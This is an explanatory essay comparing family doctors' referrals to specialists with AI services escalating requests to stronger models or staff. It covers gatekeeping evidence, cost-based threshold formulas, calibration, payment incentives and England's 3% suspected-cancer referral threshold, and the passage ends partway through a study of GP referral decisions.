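# Medical referral as a model for AI escalation: thresholds, payment and the limits of the comparison

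## How family doctors and front-line AI models pass cases on

A medical referral is a doctor's request that another doctor, usually a hospital specialist, examine a patient, advise on the case or take it over. In many countries a family doctor, or general practitioner (GP), sees nearly every patient first, deals with most of them and refers the rest. Many companies that run AI services use a similar system. A cheap, fast model takes each request first, and the harder or riskier requests go to a stronger, more expensive model or to a member of staff. The AI industry usually calls this step escalation.

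The same terms can describe referral in medicine and escalation in AI. The *gatekeeper* is the doctor or AI model that sees a case first and decides whether to handle it or pass it on. The *specialist* is the hospital doctor, human expert or stronger model that receives the cases passed on. A gatekeeper makes a *missed escalation* (in medicine, a missed referral) by keeping a case it should have passed on, and a *needless escalation* (a needless referral) by passing on a case it should have kept. A missed referral can leave a tumour to grow, while a needless one takes up a specialist's time and makes other patients wait.

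### A patient's route to a specialist

In England, patients generally cannot book a hospital specialist themselves, according to the NHS's *Referrals for specialist care*. They can go to a sexual health clinic or an emergency department without a referral, but for anything else the specialist will want a letter from their GP. The GP decides whether to refer them based on what he or she thinks is clinically necessary.

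At the first visit the GP can treat the knee with painkillers and exercises, or order an X-ray or blood tests. According to the NHS guidance, a GP will probably suggest tests or treatment first when a patient asks for a referral. A treatment can also serve as a test. In *GP strategies to avoid imaging overuse*, Norwegian GPs sometimes prescribed a medicine instead of ordering a scan, and the patient's response helped to confirm or rule out the diagnosis.

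She can also wait and review. This is a recognised technique, the "test of time", and it makes sense because roughly half of the problems that patients bring to primary care are transient or harmless. Most consultations end without a definite diagnosis, according to *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, which also warns that waiting can harm the patient unless the doctor pairs it with "safety-netting". Roger Neighbour, who coined that term in 1987, had the GP ask what should happen next if the diagnosis is right, how she would know if it was wrong, and what she would do then. For the knee, this might mean an appointment in six weeks, or sooner if the joint swells or locks. The drawback of waiting is delay in the cases that turn out to be serious.

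A GP can ask a specialist for advice without sending the patient, or she can refer the patient. If she asks for advice, she discusses the reply with the patient, according to BSW ICB (2026), the NHS body for Bath, Swindon and Wiltshire. According to NHS England (2018), GPs usually refer because they want a specialist's help in choosing the best treatment, which may involve tests that a GP surgery cannot carry out. The referral letter sets out the patient's history and anything that needs particular attention. The patient books the appointment and may be able to choose the hospital and the consultant-led team. For a non-urgent condition, the patient has the right to start treatment within 18 weeks. The GP does not have to follow the specialist's recommendations afterwards.

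Countries differ in whether patients need a GP's referral to see a specialist. *Shared decision making between patient and GP about referrals from primary care* (Rotar, Van Den Berg and colleagues, 2018) classified 18 of 32 countries as gatekeeping systems, using data from 2011 to 2013. The distinction is not always clear, and the paper lists Denmark as having no gatekeeping but then discusses it as a gatekeeper system. The information sent with a referral also varies. In Norway, where a referral is obligatory, the GP sends the specialist a detailed electronic letter, which the specialist uses to decide whom to see first. *A sequential model for the structure of health care utilization* describes how German patients, who can go straight to a specialist, get a short form with little information on it and make their own appointment. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Gesetzentwurf zum Primärversorgungssystem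 soll bis Ende November vorliegen* (2026) reported in September that two members of Germany's governing coalition expected a draft law for a primary-care-first system by the end of November, with the aim of making the system compulsory from January 2028.

Most visits end without a referral. Irish patients aged 50 and over saw a GP 4.94 times a year on average and had 0.60 hospital referrals, or about one for every eight visits, according to *How do multi-morbidity and polypharmacy affect general practice attendance and referral rates*. A separate Irish study of 7,993 consultations, *Irish GP referral rates and influencing factors*, found a similar rate of 11.7%, but individual doctors referred between 1% and 26% of their patients. *Typologies in GPs' referral practice* notes that differences in how ill patients are cannot alone explain this kind of variation.

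Doctors may set different *thresholds*. A gatekeeper passes a case on when its chance of handling the case correctly falls below the threshold, so a higher threshold means more referrals. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Doctors may also differ in *discrimination*, which is how well they tell cases that need a specialist from those that do not, whatever their threshold. If two GPs each refer 12% of their patients, but one picks the right 12% and the other picks at random, the first has much better discrimination. A threshold is useful only if the gatekeeper also has decent *calibration*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A doctor or model that is 90% sure should be right about nine times in ten. A referral rate alone doesn't show a doctor's threshold, discrimination or calibration, so the Irish study recommends reducing inappropriate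 referrals rather than making every doctor's rate the same.

### A request's route through an AI service

Suppose a phone company's customer asks its help chat why this month's bill is £40 higher than usual. A front-line model reads the message and looks up the account. If the bill shows roaming charges from a week in Turkey, the model can answer. If the records are ambiguous, it can ask the customer a question, such as whether anyone else uses the phone. Asking a question is the model's closest equivalent to ordering a medical test, and it takes little time or effort.

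The small model can't handle some requests. If a customer has changed tariff twice in the month, for example, checking the bill takes a long calculation in which a small model tends to make mistakes. The service can then hand the conversation to a stronger model, which receives the full text immediately, and the customer may notice only a pause. If the customer instead says that the calls were fraudulent and demands a refund larger than the company allows any model to grant, the request goes to a human. The customer then has to wait in a queue, perhaps until morning, and the employee who picks up the case needs a usable summary for the same reason that a Norwegian specialist needs a proper referral letter.

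Designers can trigger the handover in several ways. They can write fixed rules, such as sending every report of fraud to a human. They can have the model estimate its chance of success on each request and pass on those below a set level. Or they can use a router, a small program that sorts requests before any model tries to answer. This is like a receptionist reading a patient's complaint and booking either the GP or the hospital. Customers can also ask for a human.

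Of the GP's options, waiting and reviewing has the weakest counterpart in front-line AI. The GP will probably see the knee again. A front-line model often gets no feedback on whether its answer worked unless the customer comes back, and by then it may have no record of the first conversation.

### The gatekeeper's double role

Dusheiko, Gravelle and colleagues (2003), in *The Effects of Budgets on Doctors Behaviour*, describe the GP as a gatekeeper with two jobs. The GP is the patient's expert agent, but also rations hospital care for the employer, government or insurer that usually pays for it. They argue that gatekeepers, left alone, would tend to refer too many patients, because a generous referral shows professional care and keeps the patient loyal, and too much care causes the doctor much less trouble than too little. Payers have therefore looked for incentives to refer fewer patients.

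Norwegian GPs describe being squeezed between patients who demand a referral and their own unease about sending a hospital colleague an unnecessary one. But doctors who ration referrals may still consider what patients want. In the survey that Rotar and colleagues analysed, GPs in gatekeeping countries were somewhat less likely than GPs elsewhere to say that they shared referral decisions with the patient, but more likely to say that they always considered the patient's waiting time (34% against 22%) and costs (35% against 26%). The Netherlands, a gatekeeping country for decades, had the highest rate of shared decisions, at 92%. The doctors were reporting their own behaviour, so they probably flattered themselves somewhat. Rotar and colleagues also argue that patients might want a gatekeeper because specialists know more than patients do and can talk them into treatment they do not need,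 which a GP is better placed to notice.

A front-line model is in a similar position to a GP. The customer wants the best available answer, and the company that runs the service pays for every minute of staff time and every call to the larger model. But the company can directly set the threshold at which its model escalates a case, whereas a GP's payer can't dictate her instincts about when to refer.

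### Capitation, fees and budgets

How much a gatekeeper gains or loses by passing a case on depends on the payment method, and health systems mostly combine a few basic methods.

*Capitation* is a fixed payment per registered patient per year, however much work the doctor does. At an invented rate of £150, a practice with 2,000 patients receives £300,000 a year. The woman with the painful knee brings in £150 whether she comes once or twelve times, so each further visit takes up the practice's time without bringing in more money.

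*Fee-for-service* is payment for each consultation or procedure. Japan's national fee schedule, for example, sets the price of a first consultation at 2,880 yen. A GP paid this way may lose income by referring a patient elsewhere.

*Budget-holding* makes the gatekeeper pay for the specialist care it requests. If a practice receives £100,000 for the year's knee operations and the hospital charges £5,000 for each, the money covers twenty. If the practice requests only sixteen, £20,000 is left over. The scheme's rules determine what the practice may do with a surplus and who covers an overspend.

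Writers on health policy do not always distinguish capitation from budget-holding. Dusheiko and colleagues use "capitation" for schemes in which the gatekeeper also bears some or all of the financial risk that its patients' care will cost more than the fixed payments it receives. But a doctor can receive a fixed sum for her own work while someone else pays the hospital bill. Referring a time-consuming patient then saves her work and costs her nothing. If the practice also holds a budget for hospital care, the same referral costs it money. A company that sells a chatbot for a flat monthly fee resembles a doctor paid by capitation, since it collects the same sum however much the subscriber asks, but it is also a budget-holder because it pays for the stronger model. Some sellers of customer-service AI charge by *payment per resolution*, a price for each case the AI closes without a human.

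### Whether gatekeeping itself makes a difference

All this assumes that having a gatekeeper matters. Sripa, Hayhoe and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of GP gatekeeping on quality of care, and health outcomes*, reviewed 25 studies, 17 of them from the United States. Gatekeeping was associated with less use of specialists, fewer hospital stays and more primary care visits. In the single randomised trial, it cut specialist visits by 0.57 and hospitalisations by 0.14 per patient per year relative to direct access. Costs were mostly lower under gatekeeping, but patients preferred direct access. The cost estimates varied widely. An earlier review put the saving at between 6% and 80%, while one American study found total spending 29% higher under gatekeeping.

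The evidence on health is thin. Most of the studies counted visits and screenings and did not measure whether anyone got better. The review's conclusion includes a lower survival rate for cancer patients under gatekeeping, but this rests on one ecological study, which compared whole populations and could not follow individual patients. A small pilot study found no difference for melanoma. Two studies of surgical departments found that GPs had made the correct diagnosis in only 31% and 44% of cases, but a GP can name the wrong disease and still be right that the patient needs a surgeon.

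Later American figures also link gatekeeping to less use of specialists, though the effect is smaller. *Gatekeeping and Patterns of Outpatient Care Post Healthcare Reform* (2018) compared about 546,000 people in Massachusetts whose insurance required a GP's approval for specialist visits with 295,000 whose insurance did not. Those who needed approval averaged 0.37 new specialist visits a year, compared with 0.43 for the others, and spending on such visits was 12% lower after adjustment. The two groups may have differed in ways the data did not capture. It is also unclear how much control GPs had over access to specialists. Even in the plans that required approval, the referring doctor was the patient's assigned GP only 31% of the time, and the study raises the possibility that GPs simply approved whatever patients asked for.

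Removing gatekeeping does not always cause a surge in specialist visits. Ferris and colleagues (2001) studied Harvard Vanguard, a large medical group in Massachusetts that dropped its referral requirement in 1998. KFF Health News reported that they found only a small increase in first visits to specialists, most marked among members with back pain. The researchers warned that other plans might see different results. According to PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, they offered two explanations for the small effect. The specialists were salaried and so had little reason to fill their clinics, and less than two years had passed, perhaps too short a time for habits to change.

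Japan has tried the reverse. Patients there may go to any hospital, but since 2016 the government has required a growing list of large hospitals to charge at least 5,000 yen extra for a first visit without a referral. This raised the price of the visit for a typical patient from about 850 yen to 5,850. Iba, Sugiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Referral Rates After the Mandate of Charging Additional Fees*, tracked 405,087 first visits to 19 hospitals in one prefecture, using large hospitals outside the scheme as a control. The share of patients arriving with a referral rose by 5.1 percentage points at regional hospitals with 500 or more beds when the charge became compulsory for them, and by 4.5 points at those with 400 to 499 beds. It did not rise at smaller regional hospitals, and it fell at the one university-type hospital.

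These results need careful reading because the groups are tiny, with two hospitals in one and five in another, and because the share of referred patients at the 400-to-499-bed hospitals had already risen 3.5 points in 2016, two years before the charge became compulsory for them. At the largest regional hospitals, average first visits per month fell from 234 to 187, while the number of referred patients among them fell only from 109 to 105. The share therefore rose mainly because fewer people came without a letter, and there is little sign that more people went to a GP to get one. The insured population was also shrinking, and the later years include the pandemic. Iba and colleagues say that the effect on health is unclear.

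*Gatekeeper Effects on Patterns of Physician Use* (Hurley, Freund and Gage, 1991) examined two trial programmes in Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Patients with a gatekeeper were significantly less likely to see a specialist than similar patients without one. But primary care visits rose to make up for the lost specialist care only where the gatekeepers earned a fee for each service.

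## Calculating when to pass a case on, and how pay shifts the answer

### The best threshold

A gatekeeper that keeps a case saves the specialist's time but is usually more likely to get the case wrong. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2020) describes the decision as a trade-off between that time and the cost of failing to solve the customer's problem. Putting a price on both makes it possible to calculate a threshold for passing a case on.

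Let *p* be the chance that the gatekeeper handles the case correctly, and *e* what it spends on trying, such as ten minutes of a doctor's time or a few cents of computing. The specialist handles the case correctly with chance *q* and costs *c*. An error by either one costs *L*, which includes all the consequences, such as harm to the patient, a refund or a second visit.

If the gatekeeper keeps the case, the expected cost is its own effort plus the chance of an error times the cost of an error:

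*e* + (1 − *p*)*L*

If it passes the case on, the expected cost is:

*c* + (1 − *q*)*L*

Passing on is cheaper when *c* + (1 − *q*)*L* is less than *e* + (1 − *p*)*L*. Subtracting *L* from both sides leaves *c* − *qL* < *e* − *pL*. Moving the terms around and dividing by *L* gives the rule. Pass the case on when

*p* < *q* − (*c* − *e*)/*L*

The right-hand side is the threshold that gives the lowest total cost to everyone, including the patient or customer.

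An invented phone company's help chat spends $0.20 on each billing question it answers. A member of staff costs $8 per question and gets 98% right. A wrong answer costs $200 on average in refunds, repeat calls and lost customers. The best threshold is 0.98 − 7.80/200, or 0.941. When the model has exactly a 94.1% chance of answering correctly, keeping the question costs $12 on average ($0.20 plus 5.9% of $200), the same as passing it to a member of staff ($8 plus 2% of $200).

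A model that is right nine times in ten should still pass the question on, because the $8 cost of staff time is small next to the $200 cost of an error. If an error cost only $20, the threshold would fall to 0.59. At $7 it would be below zero, and no question would be worth a staff member's time. At $2,000 it would be 0.976. The threshold cannot rise above 0.98, the staff's own accuracy, because however bad an error is, there is no point in paying to pass a case to someone more likely to make it. A service that handles both fraud reports and questions about opening hours therefore needs more than one threshold.

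DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use a simpler version for language models. They count the human's judgement as the correct answer (*q* = 1) and treat the model's own effort as free (*e* = 0), so the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/*L*. They prove that only this threshold minimises expected cost, provided the model's confidence is accurate. If an error costs four times as much as escalating, the model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure.

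For the phone company, the simpler formula gives a threshold of 0.96 instead of 0.941, which sends staff slightly too many questions. The gap widens if staff are less reliable. If they got only 90% of questions right, the best threshold would be 0.861, but the simpler formula would still give 0.96.

Freeman and colleagues point out that the best referral rate depends on how complex the customers' needs are, as well as on the threshold. Suppose the phone company's questions range evenly from ones the model always gets right to ones it gets right half the time. With a threshold of 0.941, the model should keep only the easiest 12%. At a company with simpler bills, it might keep 90% at the same threshold.

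All this assumes that nobody notices an error until it has done its damage, but some failures are obvious at once. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a gatekeeper that works through a list of possible solutions and, whenever one fails, either tries the next or transfers the customer. A failed attempt then wastes only time. Suppose it causes the phone company's customer $2 worth of annoyance before the question goes to staff. Trying first is now worthwhile whenever the model has more than about a 16% chance of success, compared with 94.1% when errors stay hidden. A customer who still can't log in after a password reset will say so, but one who gets a wrong explanation of a roaming charge may believe it. A GP's "test of time" likewise works only for illnesses in which a treatment's failure is noticeable.

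How a gatekeeper hands over a case also affects *c*. In a survey by Dada and colleagues, customers preferred a "warm" transfer, in which the first agent explains the problem to the expert before leaving the call, even if it meant a longer wait. They strongly disliked "cold" transfers, in which the agent passes them on without any context. According to the paper, chatbots typically can't provide warm transfers. A company could easily leave the burden on customers who have to start again out of the calculation.

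### When the gatekeeper misjudges its chances

A gatekeeper has to estimate *p*. If its estimates are always too high by the same amount, it behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount. Suppose the phone company's model is overconfident by five percentage points. When it estimates 94.1%, it is right 89.1% of the time, so its effective threshold is 0.891. It keeps the questions between 89.1% and 94.1% that it should have passed on. At the bottom of that range, each one costs an average of $22 instead of $12.

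If the model is underconfident by five points, the effective threshold rises to 0.991, and the company wastes up to $10 on each question it sends to staff unnecessarily. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If questions are spread evenly around the threshold, doubling the bias roughly quadruples the loss, because the model misplaces twice as many questions and the average misplaced question costs twice as much.

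A constant bias is easy to correct once the company has measured it. The company can tell the overconfident model to escalate whenever it is less than 99.1% sure. But the bias may differ between kinds of question, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found when they tested language models, and then no single correction works for all of them.

Poor discrimination is harder to fix. If a model can't tell easy questions from hard ones, its best estimate of being right on any question is its average accuracy. It should then send everything to staff if that average is 90%, and keep everything if it is 95%. Its calibration may be perfect in both cases, but no choice of threshold will separate the easy questions from the hard ones.

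### When the specialist or the gatekeeper is busy

So far *c* has been a fixed price. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, argue that a fixed price is reasonable for crowdsourcing, where a company can buy as many human answers as it likes, but wrong for a fixed team of radiologists or fraud investigators. Each case that joins their queue delays the cases behind it. Wang and Rachev call the cost of this delay the "shadow price" of capacity, and it rises with the backlog. If one more question delays the phone company's other customers at a cost of $10, *c* is $18 and the best threshold falls from 0.941 to 0.891.

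This is also the effective threshold of the model that was overconfident by five points. The same questions would go to staff in both cases, although one model is responding sensibly to a long queue and the other is making expensive mistakes. To tell which it has, the company needs to check the model's accuracy on the questions it keeps, as well as the length of the queue.

Wang and Rachev also consider a model that becomes less reliable over time, as a fraud detector might when criminals change their methods. The gatekeeper should then escalate more cases and let the queue grow for a while. But if too many cases arrive and the model has become too unreliable, no escalation policy can keep errors down without the queue growing indefinitely, so the company must hire more experts or repair the model.

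*Queue & AI* (2026) applies the same idea to people who check AI drafts and can choose how long to spend on each. The longer they look, the more likely they are to catch an error, but each minute they spend makes everyone else in the queue wait longer. A draft is worth checking only if its risk of error exceeds a minimum, and that minimum rises when each minute of review adds more waiting.

Escalating less also limits what can be learned from experts, a drawback the threshold formula leaves out. In the simulations in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), an algorithm decides whether to accept a language model's answer or ask an expert, and uses the experts' answers to improve later decisions. When expert review became more expensive, the algorithm asked less often and gathered useful feedback more slowly. Above a certain price it stopped asking and was only as accurate as the language model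 alone. A specialist's reply can likewise help a gatekeeper with future cases as well as the current one, which is a reason to pass on slightly more cases than the formula gives, at least early on.

A busy gatekeeper has the opposite effect. Its own time becomes more valuable, so *e* rises and the best threshold rises with it. *Gatekeepers at work* examined midwives in a maternity unit, who can look after a mother themselves or refer her to a specialist. When each midwife had more patients, the midwives referred more often and gave fewer epidurals to mothers with simpler needs. Dada and colleagues note that a chatbot can handle a virtually unlimited number of enquiries, so it doesn't face this pressure. On a busy day, only an AI service's specialists have a queue, which gives the service a reason to pass on fewer cases rather than more.

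### What the gatekeeper itself gains

The best threshold depends on everyone's costs, but a gatekeeper may care mainly about its own. Let *f* be the fee it receives for keeping a case and *r* the fee for passing one on. The gatekeeper pays a share *s* of the specialist's cost and bears a share *k* of the cost of an error. The share *k* can come from legal liability, lost business or a doctor's concern for her patient.

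If the gatekeeper keeps the case, its expected gain is *f* − *e* − *k*(1 − *p*)*L*. If it passes the case on, its expected gain is *r* − *sc* − *k*(1 − *q*)*L*. It does better by passing on when

*p* < *q* − (*sc* + *f* − *e* − *r*)/(*kL*)

When *s* = 1, *k* = 1 and *f* = *r*, the two fees cancel out and this threshold equals the best one. A gatekeeper that pays the whole cost of the specialist and of any error, and earns the same fee whether or not it passes the case on, has no reason to use a different threshold.

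Few gatekeepers bear the whole cost of their errors. Suppose the phone company buys its help chat from a vendor that bears 2% of that cost, or $4 of each $200, because dissatisfied clients occasionally cancel their contracts. The other figures stay the same.

| How the phone company pays the vendor | Vendor's threshold | What the vendor passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, with no charge for escalating | 1.03 | Everything |
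| $0.99 for each question kept | 0.78 | Questions it has less than a 78% chance of answering correctly |
| No fee per question, and the vendor pays staff costs | −0.97 | Nothing |
| For comparison, the best threshold | 0.941 | Questions it has less than a 94.1% chance of answering correctly |

With a flat fee, the vendor passes on even questions it is 99% likely to get right, because passing one on saves it 16 cents, although the total cost rises by $9.80. With a fee of $0.99 per kept question, it keeps questions it is only 85% likely to get right. Keeping one leaves it 27 cents better off but raises the total cost by $18.20. If the vendor has to pay the staff costs, it would rather give an answer it knows is wrong, which costs it $4.20, than spend $8 on a correct one.

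The vendor's small gains can add up to large losses overall. With the even mix of questions described earlier, the vendor should keep 118 out of every 1,000, but the $0.99 fee leads it to keep 435. It collects about $314 more in fees, while the total cost of handling the questions rises by about $5,000.

A fee per kept case can still leave the vendor's threshold at the best level, as long as *f* − *r* + *sc* equals *kc* + (1 − *k*)*e*, which in this example is about 36 cents. The company could pay the vendor 36 cents for each question it keeps, or charge it 36 cents for each one it escalates. It could also leave the fee at $0.99 and make the vendor bear 10% of error costs, which brings the threshold to almost exactly 0.941. But the company may not know *k*. If it sets the fee at 36 cents and the vendor bears only 1% of error costs, the threshold drops to about 0.90.

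The share *s* can also be very small. In Dusheiko and colleagues' model of English practices, a practice without its own budget for operations shared any saving with about 100 others, so *s* was about 0.01. A practice with its own budget faced the full price. Even so, having a budget led practices to send only 3.3% fewer patients for planned hospital admission, far from the complete stop in the table. One likely reason is that doctors care about what happens to their patients, which makes *k* much larger than 2%. The partners also couldn't pay themselves the surplus directly.

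### Contracts for gatekeepers

Economists have looked for contracts that work even when the payer can't see what the gatekeeper sees. In Shumsky and Pinker's model (*Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, 2003), a gatekeeper is less likely to succeed as problems become more complex. The firm wants each gatekeeper to refer at the best rate, but only the gatekeeper knows how complex a problem is and its own skill at solving such problems. Shumsky and Pinker find that a bonus tied to the referral rate doesn't always produce the best result. The firm may also need a bonus for the number of customers served, because a gatekeeper can refer the right proportion of customers while serving very few of them.

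They also consider two types of gatekeeper with different abilities. The firm can offer two contracts designed so that each type chooses the one meant for it, or a single contract that leads both types to make the right decisions. Either approach can achieve the best result in the model, though a real firm may have gatekeepers of many abilities and only a rough idea of its costs.

The threshold formula also assumes that the gatekeeper has examined the case properly. *GPs’ payment contracts and their referral practice* (Mariñoso and Jelovac, 2003) drops this assumption. In its model, the insurer can't see how much effort a GP puts into a diagnosis, so a GP could save effort by treating everyone or referring everyone. *Gatekeeping versus Direct-Access when Patient Information Matters* (González, 2008) reports that the best contract in this model makes the GP bear part of the cost of the treatment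 she provides and gives her a bonus for not referring.

An invented example shows why the contract needs both parts. Half of a GP's patients need a specialist. Careful diagnosis always identifies them, but takes effort she values at £10 per patient. She receives a fixed payment per patient, with £25 deducted whenever she treats someone and £50 whenever she refers someone. Careful diagnosis is her cheapest option, at an average of £47.50 per patient. Referring everyone costs her £50 per patient, and so does treating everyone, because half of them come back and need a referral as well. Without the £25 deduction for treatment, she would do better to treat everyone and wait to see who came back.

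Mariñoso and Jelovac conclude that gatekeeping is better than direct access to specialists wherever GPs' incentives matter. González argues that this leaves out patients' choices. In her model, some patients who believe they are seriously ill refuse the GP's treatment and pay for a private specialist. If enough patients do this, a gatekeeping system may be unable to give GPs the right incentives, and direct access can be better.

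But direct access is better only if patients are moderately good at judging their own illness. If they are bad at it, too many go to a specialist needlessly. If they are very good at it, nearly everyone who chooses the GP has something minor, so the GP has little reason to make a careful diagnosis.

Allard, Jelovac and Léger (2011), in *Treatment and referral decisions under different physician payment mechanisms*, compare contracts that health systems actually use. In their model, GPs differ in how accurately they diagnose and in how much weight they give to the patient's health. This weight plays the same role as *k*. The specialist is always right. If a GP wrongly keeps a patient, the patient gets worse and needs the specialist anyway.

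They first work out what GPs should do. Suppose that 90% of patients have a minor illness, that a needless referral wastes £200 and that a missed one costs £5,000. Referring everyone then wastes an average of £180 per patient, and treating everyone loses £500. A GP should rely on her own diagnosis only if her accuracy is above the larger average loss divided by the sum of the two, which here is 74%. Below that, she should refer everyone. If a missed referral cost only £1,000, treating everyone would lose just £100 per patient, and a GP with an accuracy below 64% should treat everyone. This is the discrimination problem again, since a gatekeeper that sorts cases too inaccurately should handle them all the same way.

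Allard and colleagues then ask what GPs would do under each payment method. Under capitation, when someone else pays the hospital, every GP refers every patient, however able or caring she is. Referring saves her work, and the specialist never makes a mistake. This contradicts the common belief that capitation keeps costs down.

The result is stark because of its assumptions. If specialists sometimes make mistakes, a GP who cares about her patients has a reason to keep the easy cases. A gatekeeper on a flat fee, with the phone company's costs and *k* = 1, would keep any case it was more than 98.1% sure of (a threshold of 0.981). A real GP also has to write the referral letter and may worry about wasting a colleague's time.

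Under fee-for-service, GPs who care little about their patients treat everyone, because each treatment earns them money. GPs who care a lot but diagnose poorly refer everyone. Those who care a lot and diagnose accurately follow their diagnosis. Budget-holding often leads to similar behaviour, although here the GP keeps patients to avoid paying the specialist. But if a specialist costs little more than the GP's own care plus the later bills for patients she wrongly kept, she has little reason to keep anyone, and the results are close to those under capitation.

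None of the three contracts (capitation, fee-for-service and budget-holding) is best in every case. When needless referrals are the bigger worry, capitation is the worst. Fee-for-service then suits accurate GPs who care moderately about their patients, and budget-holding suits the rest. When missed referrals are the bigger worry, capitation is best if most GPs are inaccurate or selfish, because it at least gets patients to a specialist. Fee-for-service and budget-holding are better if GPs are both accurate and caring. Allard and colleagues say a payer would need to measure how these traits are distributed among real GPs before relying on these results.

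*Health Service Gatekeepers* (2004) concludes that a gatekeeper who must pay for all treatment out of a fixed fee has too strong an incentive to economise when treatment is expected to be worth more than it costs. Letting patients choose between a gatekeeper with an incentive contract and one without is also difficult, since in one of the paper's scenarios they always prefer the one without.

Some of this theory carries over to AI services, where the customer may not know which model answered. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) considers a user who wants a strong model to summarise medical records, while the provider would prefer to use a cheaper one. Paying the provider by performance could correct this, but checking the summaries costs money. One of the paper's contracts uses an easy signal, the length of the answer, to decide whether a closer inspection is worthwhile.

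*Outsourcing a Two‐Level Service Process* (2012) finds that a company that outsources only its gatekeepers or only its experts can write a contract that achieves the best result, but such a contract may not exist if it outsources both to the same vendor. A phone company that buys its chatbot and call centre from one vendor could therefore find it harder to get the right cases escalated.

A company can also take the decision away from the gatekeeper instead of looking for the right contract. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, an undated INSEAD working paper, compares human gatekeepers with an algorithm that routes customers directly. A person can learn things in conversation that aren't in the algorithm's data, but the company can't verify them, so it can't fully stop the person from using that discretion for private gain. The algorithm is better when the person's incentives distort decisions more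 than the extra information improves them. Having an algorithm screen customers before a human gatekeeper sees them reduces missed referrals but not needless ones.

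## Suspected cancer in England: a referral threshold set at 3% risk

For most illnesses, GPs decide for themselves how much risk justifies a referral, but for suspected cancer a committee set a numerical threshold. *Suspected cancer* (2015), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, lists the symptoms that call for an urgent referral. For example, a 45-year-old who coughs up blood for no known reason or has jaundice should get one. Most of these rules are based on the principle that a set of symptoms justifies an urgent referral if at least 3% of the patients with those symptoms turn out to have cancer.

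According to NICE, few recommendations in the previous guideline covered symptoms with a cancer risk below 5%. The committee wanted to improve diagnosis, weighed the financial cost and clinical drawbacks of referring more people, and agreed on a threshold of 3%. It used a lower threshold for children, without naming a figure, and did not apply the 3% threshold to tests that GPs can routinely order themselves, such as chest X-rays. NICE has since described the approach as pragmatic and based on consensus. GPs can depart from the guideline when their judgement of a patient differs.

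GPs refer patients whose risk of cancer is above NICE's figure, whereas a gatekeeper refers cases when the chance of handling them correctly is below a threshold. If keeping a patient is correct whenever she doesn't have cancer, a 3% risk corresponds to a threshold of 97%. Lowering NICE's figure from 5% to 3% therefore raised the equivalent threshold from 95% to 97%, which means more referrals.

Of 100 patients at exactly 3% risk, three have cancer and 97 do not, so at this threshold the NHS accepts about 32 referrals of people without cancer for each cancer found. At a 5% threshold it would accept 19. Referring these borderline patients makes sense only if missing a cancer is at least 32 times as bad as referring someone who does not have it. The GP could not have known which patient was ill, so the 32 referrals are not mistakes. Most referred patients should be well above the threshold.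 In the year to March 2023, according to NHS England, 6.0% of urgent referrals led to a cancer diagnosis, or one for every 16 that did not.

### A stool test before referral

For suspected lower-bowel cancer, the share that year was only 2.8%. Changes in bowel habit and abdominal pain are common and usually have a harmless cause. The hospital investigation is often a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel.

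Since 2023 NICE has recommended that GPs first offer most of these patients a faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which measures haemoglobin, the red protein in blood, in a stool sample. GPs should refer anyone whose sample contains at least 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of faeces. *Faecal immunochemical tests for patients with symptoms suggestive of colorectal cancer* pooled the results of 37 studies. At this cut-off, the two brands that NICE recommends each detected about 90% of bowel cancers. Among patients without bowel cancer, one brand correctly gave a negative result to 83% and the other to 78%.

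Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 3% risk, and the test detects 90% of cancers and clears 80% of patients without cancer.

| | Refer everyone | Refer only those who test positive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients referred | 1,000 | 221 |
| Cancers among them | 30 | 27 |
| Referrals without cancer for each cancer found | 32 | 7 |
| Patients with cancer not referred | 0 | 3 |

A positive result raises a patient's risk from 3% to about 12%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.4%. The test spares 776 people without cancer a hospital visit, but it misses three cancers that the GP has to catch later. NICE therefore wants safety-netting for patients who test negative and for those who never return a sample.

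With the same figures, a positive result puts a patient's risk above 3% if it started above roughly 0.7%, and a negative result puts it below 3% if it started below about 20%. For patients who start between 0.7% and 20%, the result decides whether the GP refers. The GP should refer a patient who starts at 30% whatever the result. This fits two exceptions in the guideline: patients with a rectal mass don't need the test before referral, and a negative result should not delay referral when a GP strongly suspects cancer.

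The cut-off is a threshold too, because lowering it would find more cancers but send more healthy people for a colonoscopy. Patients differ on where it should be, according to patient experts in NICE's *Committee discussion*. *Real‐World Performance of FIT Triage for Symptomatic Colonoscopy* describes concerns about both missed disease and the load that false positives put on endoscopy services. A single cut-off may also not suit every patient. In April 2026 NICE set age-specific cut-offs for CA125, a blood test for ovarian cancer. A level of 24 units per millilitre now leads to an urgent ultrasound scan for a woman in her sixties, while the cut-off for a woman in her forties is 35.

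Urgent referrals find cancer most often where GPs have a good test of their own, according to *Trends and variation in urgent referrals for suspected cancer 2009/2010–2019/2020* (Smith, Sansom and colleagues, 2021). In 2019/20, 15% of urgent referrals for suspected lung cancer led to a cancer diagnosis, as did 16% for urological cancers and 20% for blood cancers. But only 32% of patients treated for lung cancer had been urgently referred for it. Many still arrive as emergencies, and the first chest X-ray misses about a fifth of lung cancers.

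### Skill and willingness to refer

When a practice's referred patients often turn out to have cancer, its GPs may be good at recognising the disease, or they may refer only the most obvious cases. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* (Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues, 2018) separated these two explanations using signal detection theory, a method for analysing repeated yes-or-no judgements made on uncertain evidence.

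Researchers gave 216 English GPs short descriptions of 44 imaginary patients with symptoms such as a cough, fatigue or weight loss, and calculated each patient's risk of lung cancer from age, smoking and symptoms. The GPs could ask for a chest X-ray, which was normal for all but two of the patients. A normal X-ray lowers the risk, so the researchers set the threshold for urgent referral at a pre-X-ray risk of 6.43%, which a normal result reduces to NICE's 3%. Half of the patients were above this threshold and needed an urgent referral. The GPs urgently referred 46.4% of those patients and 22.8% of those below it.

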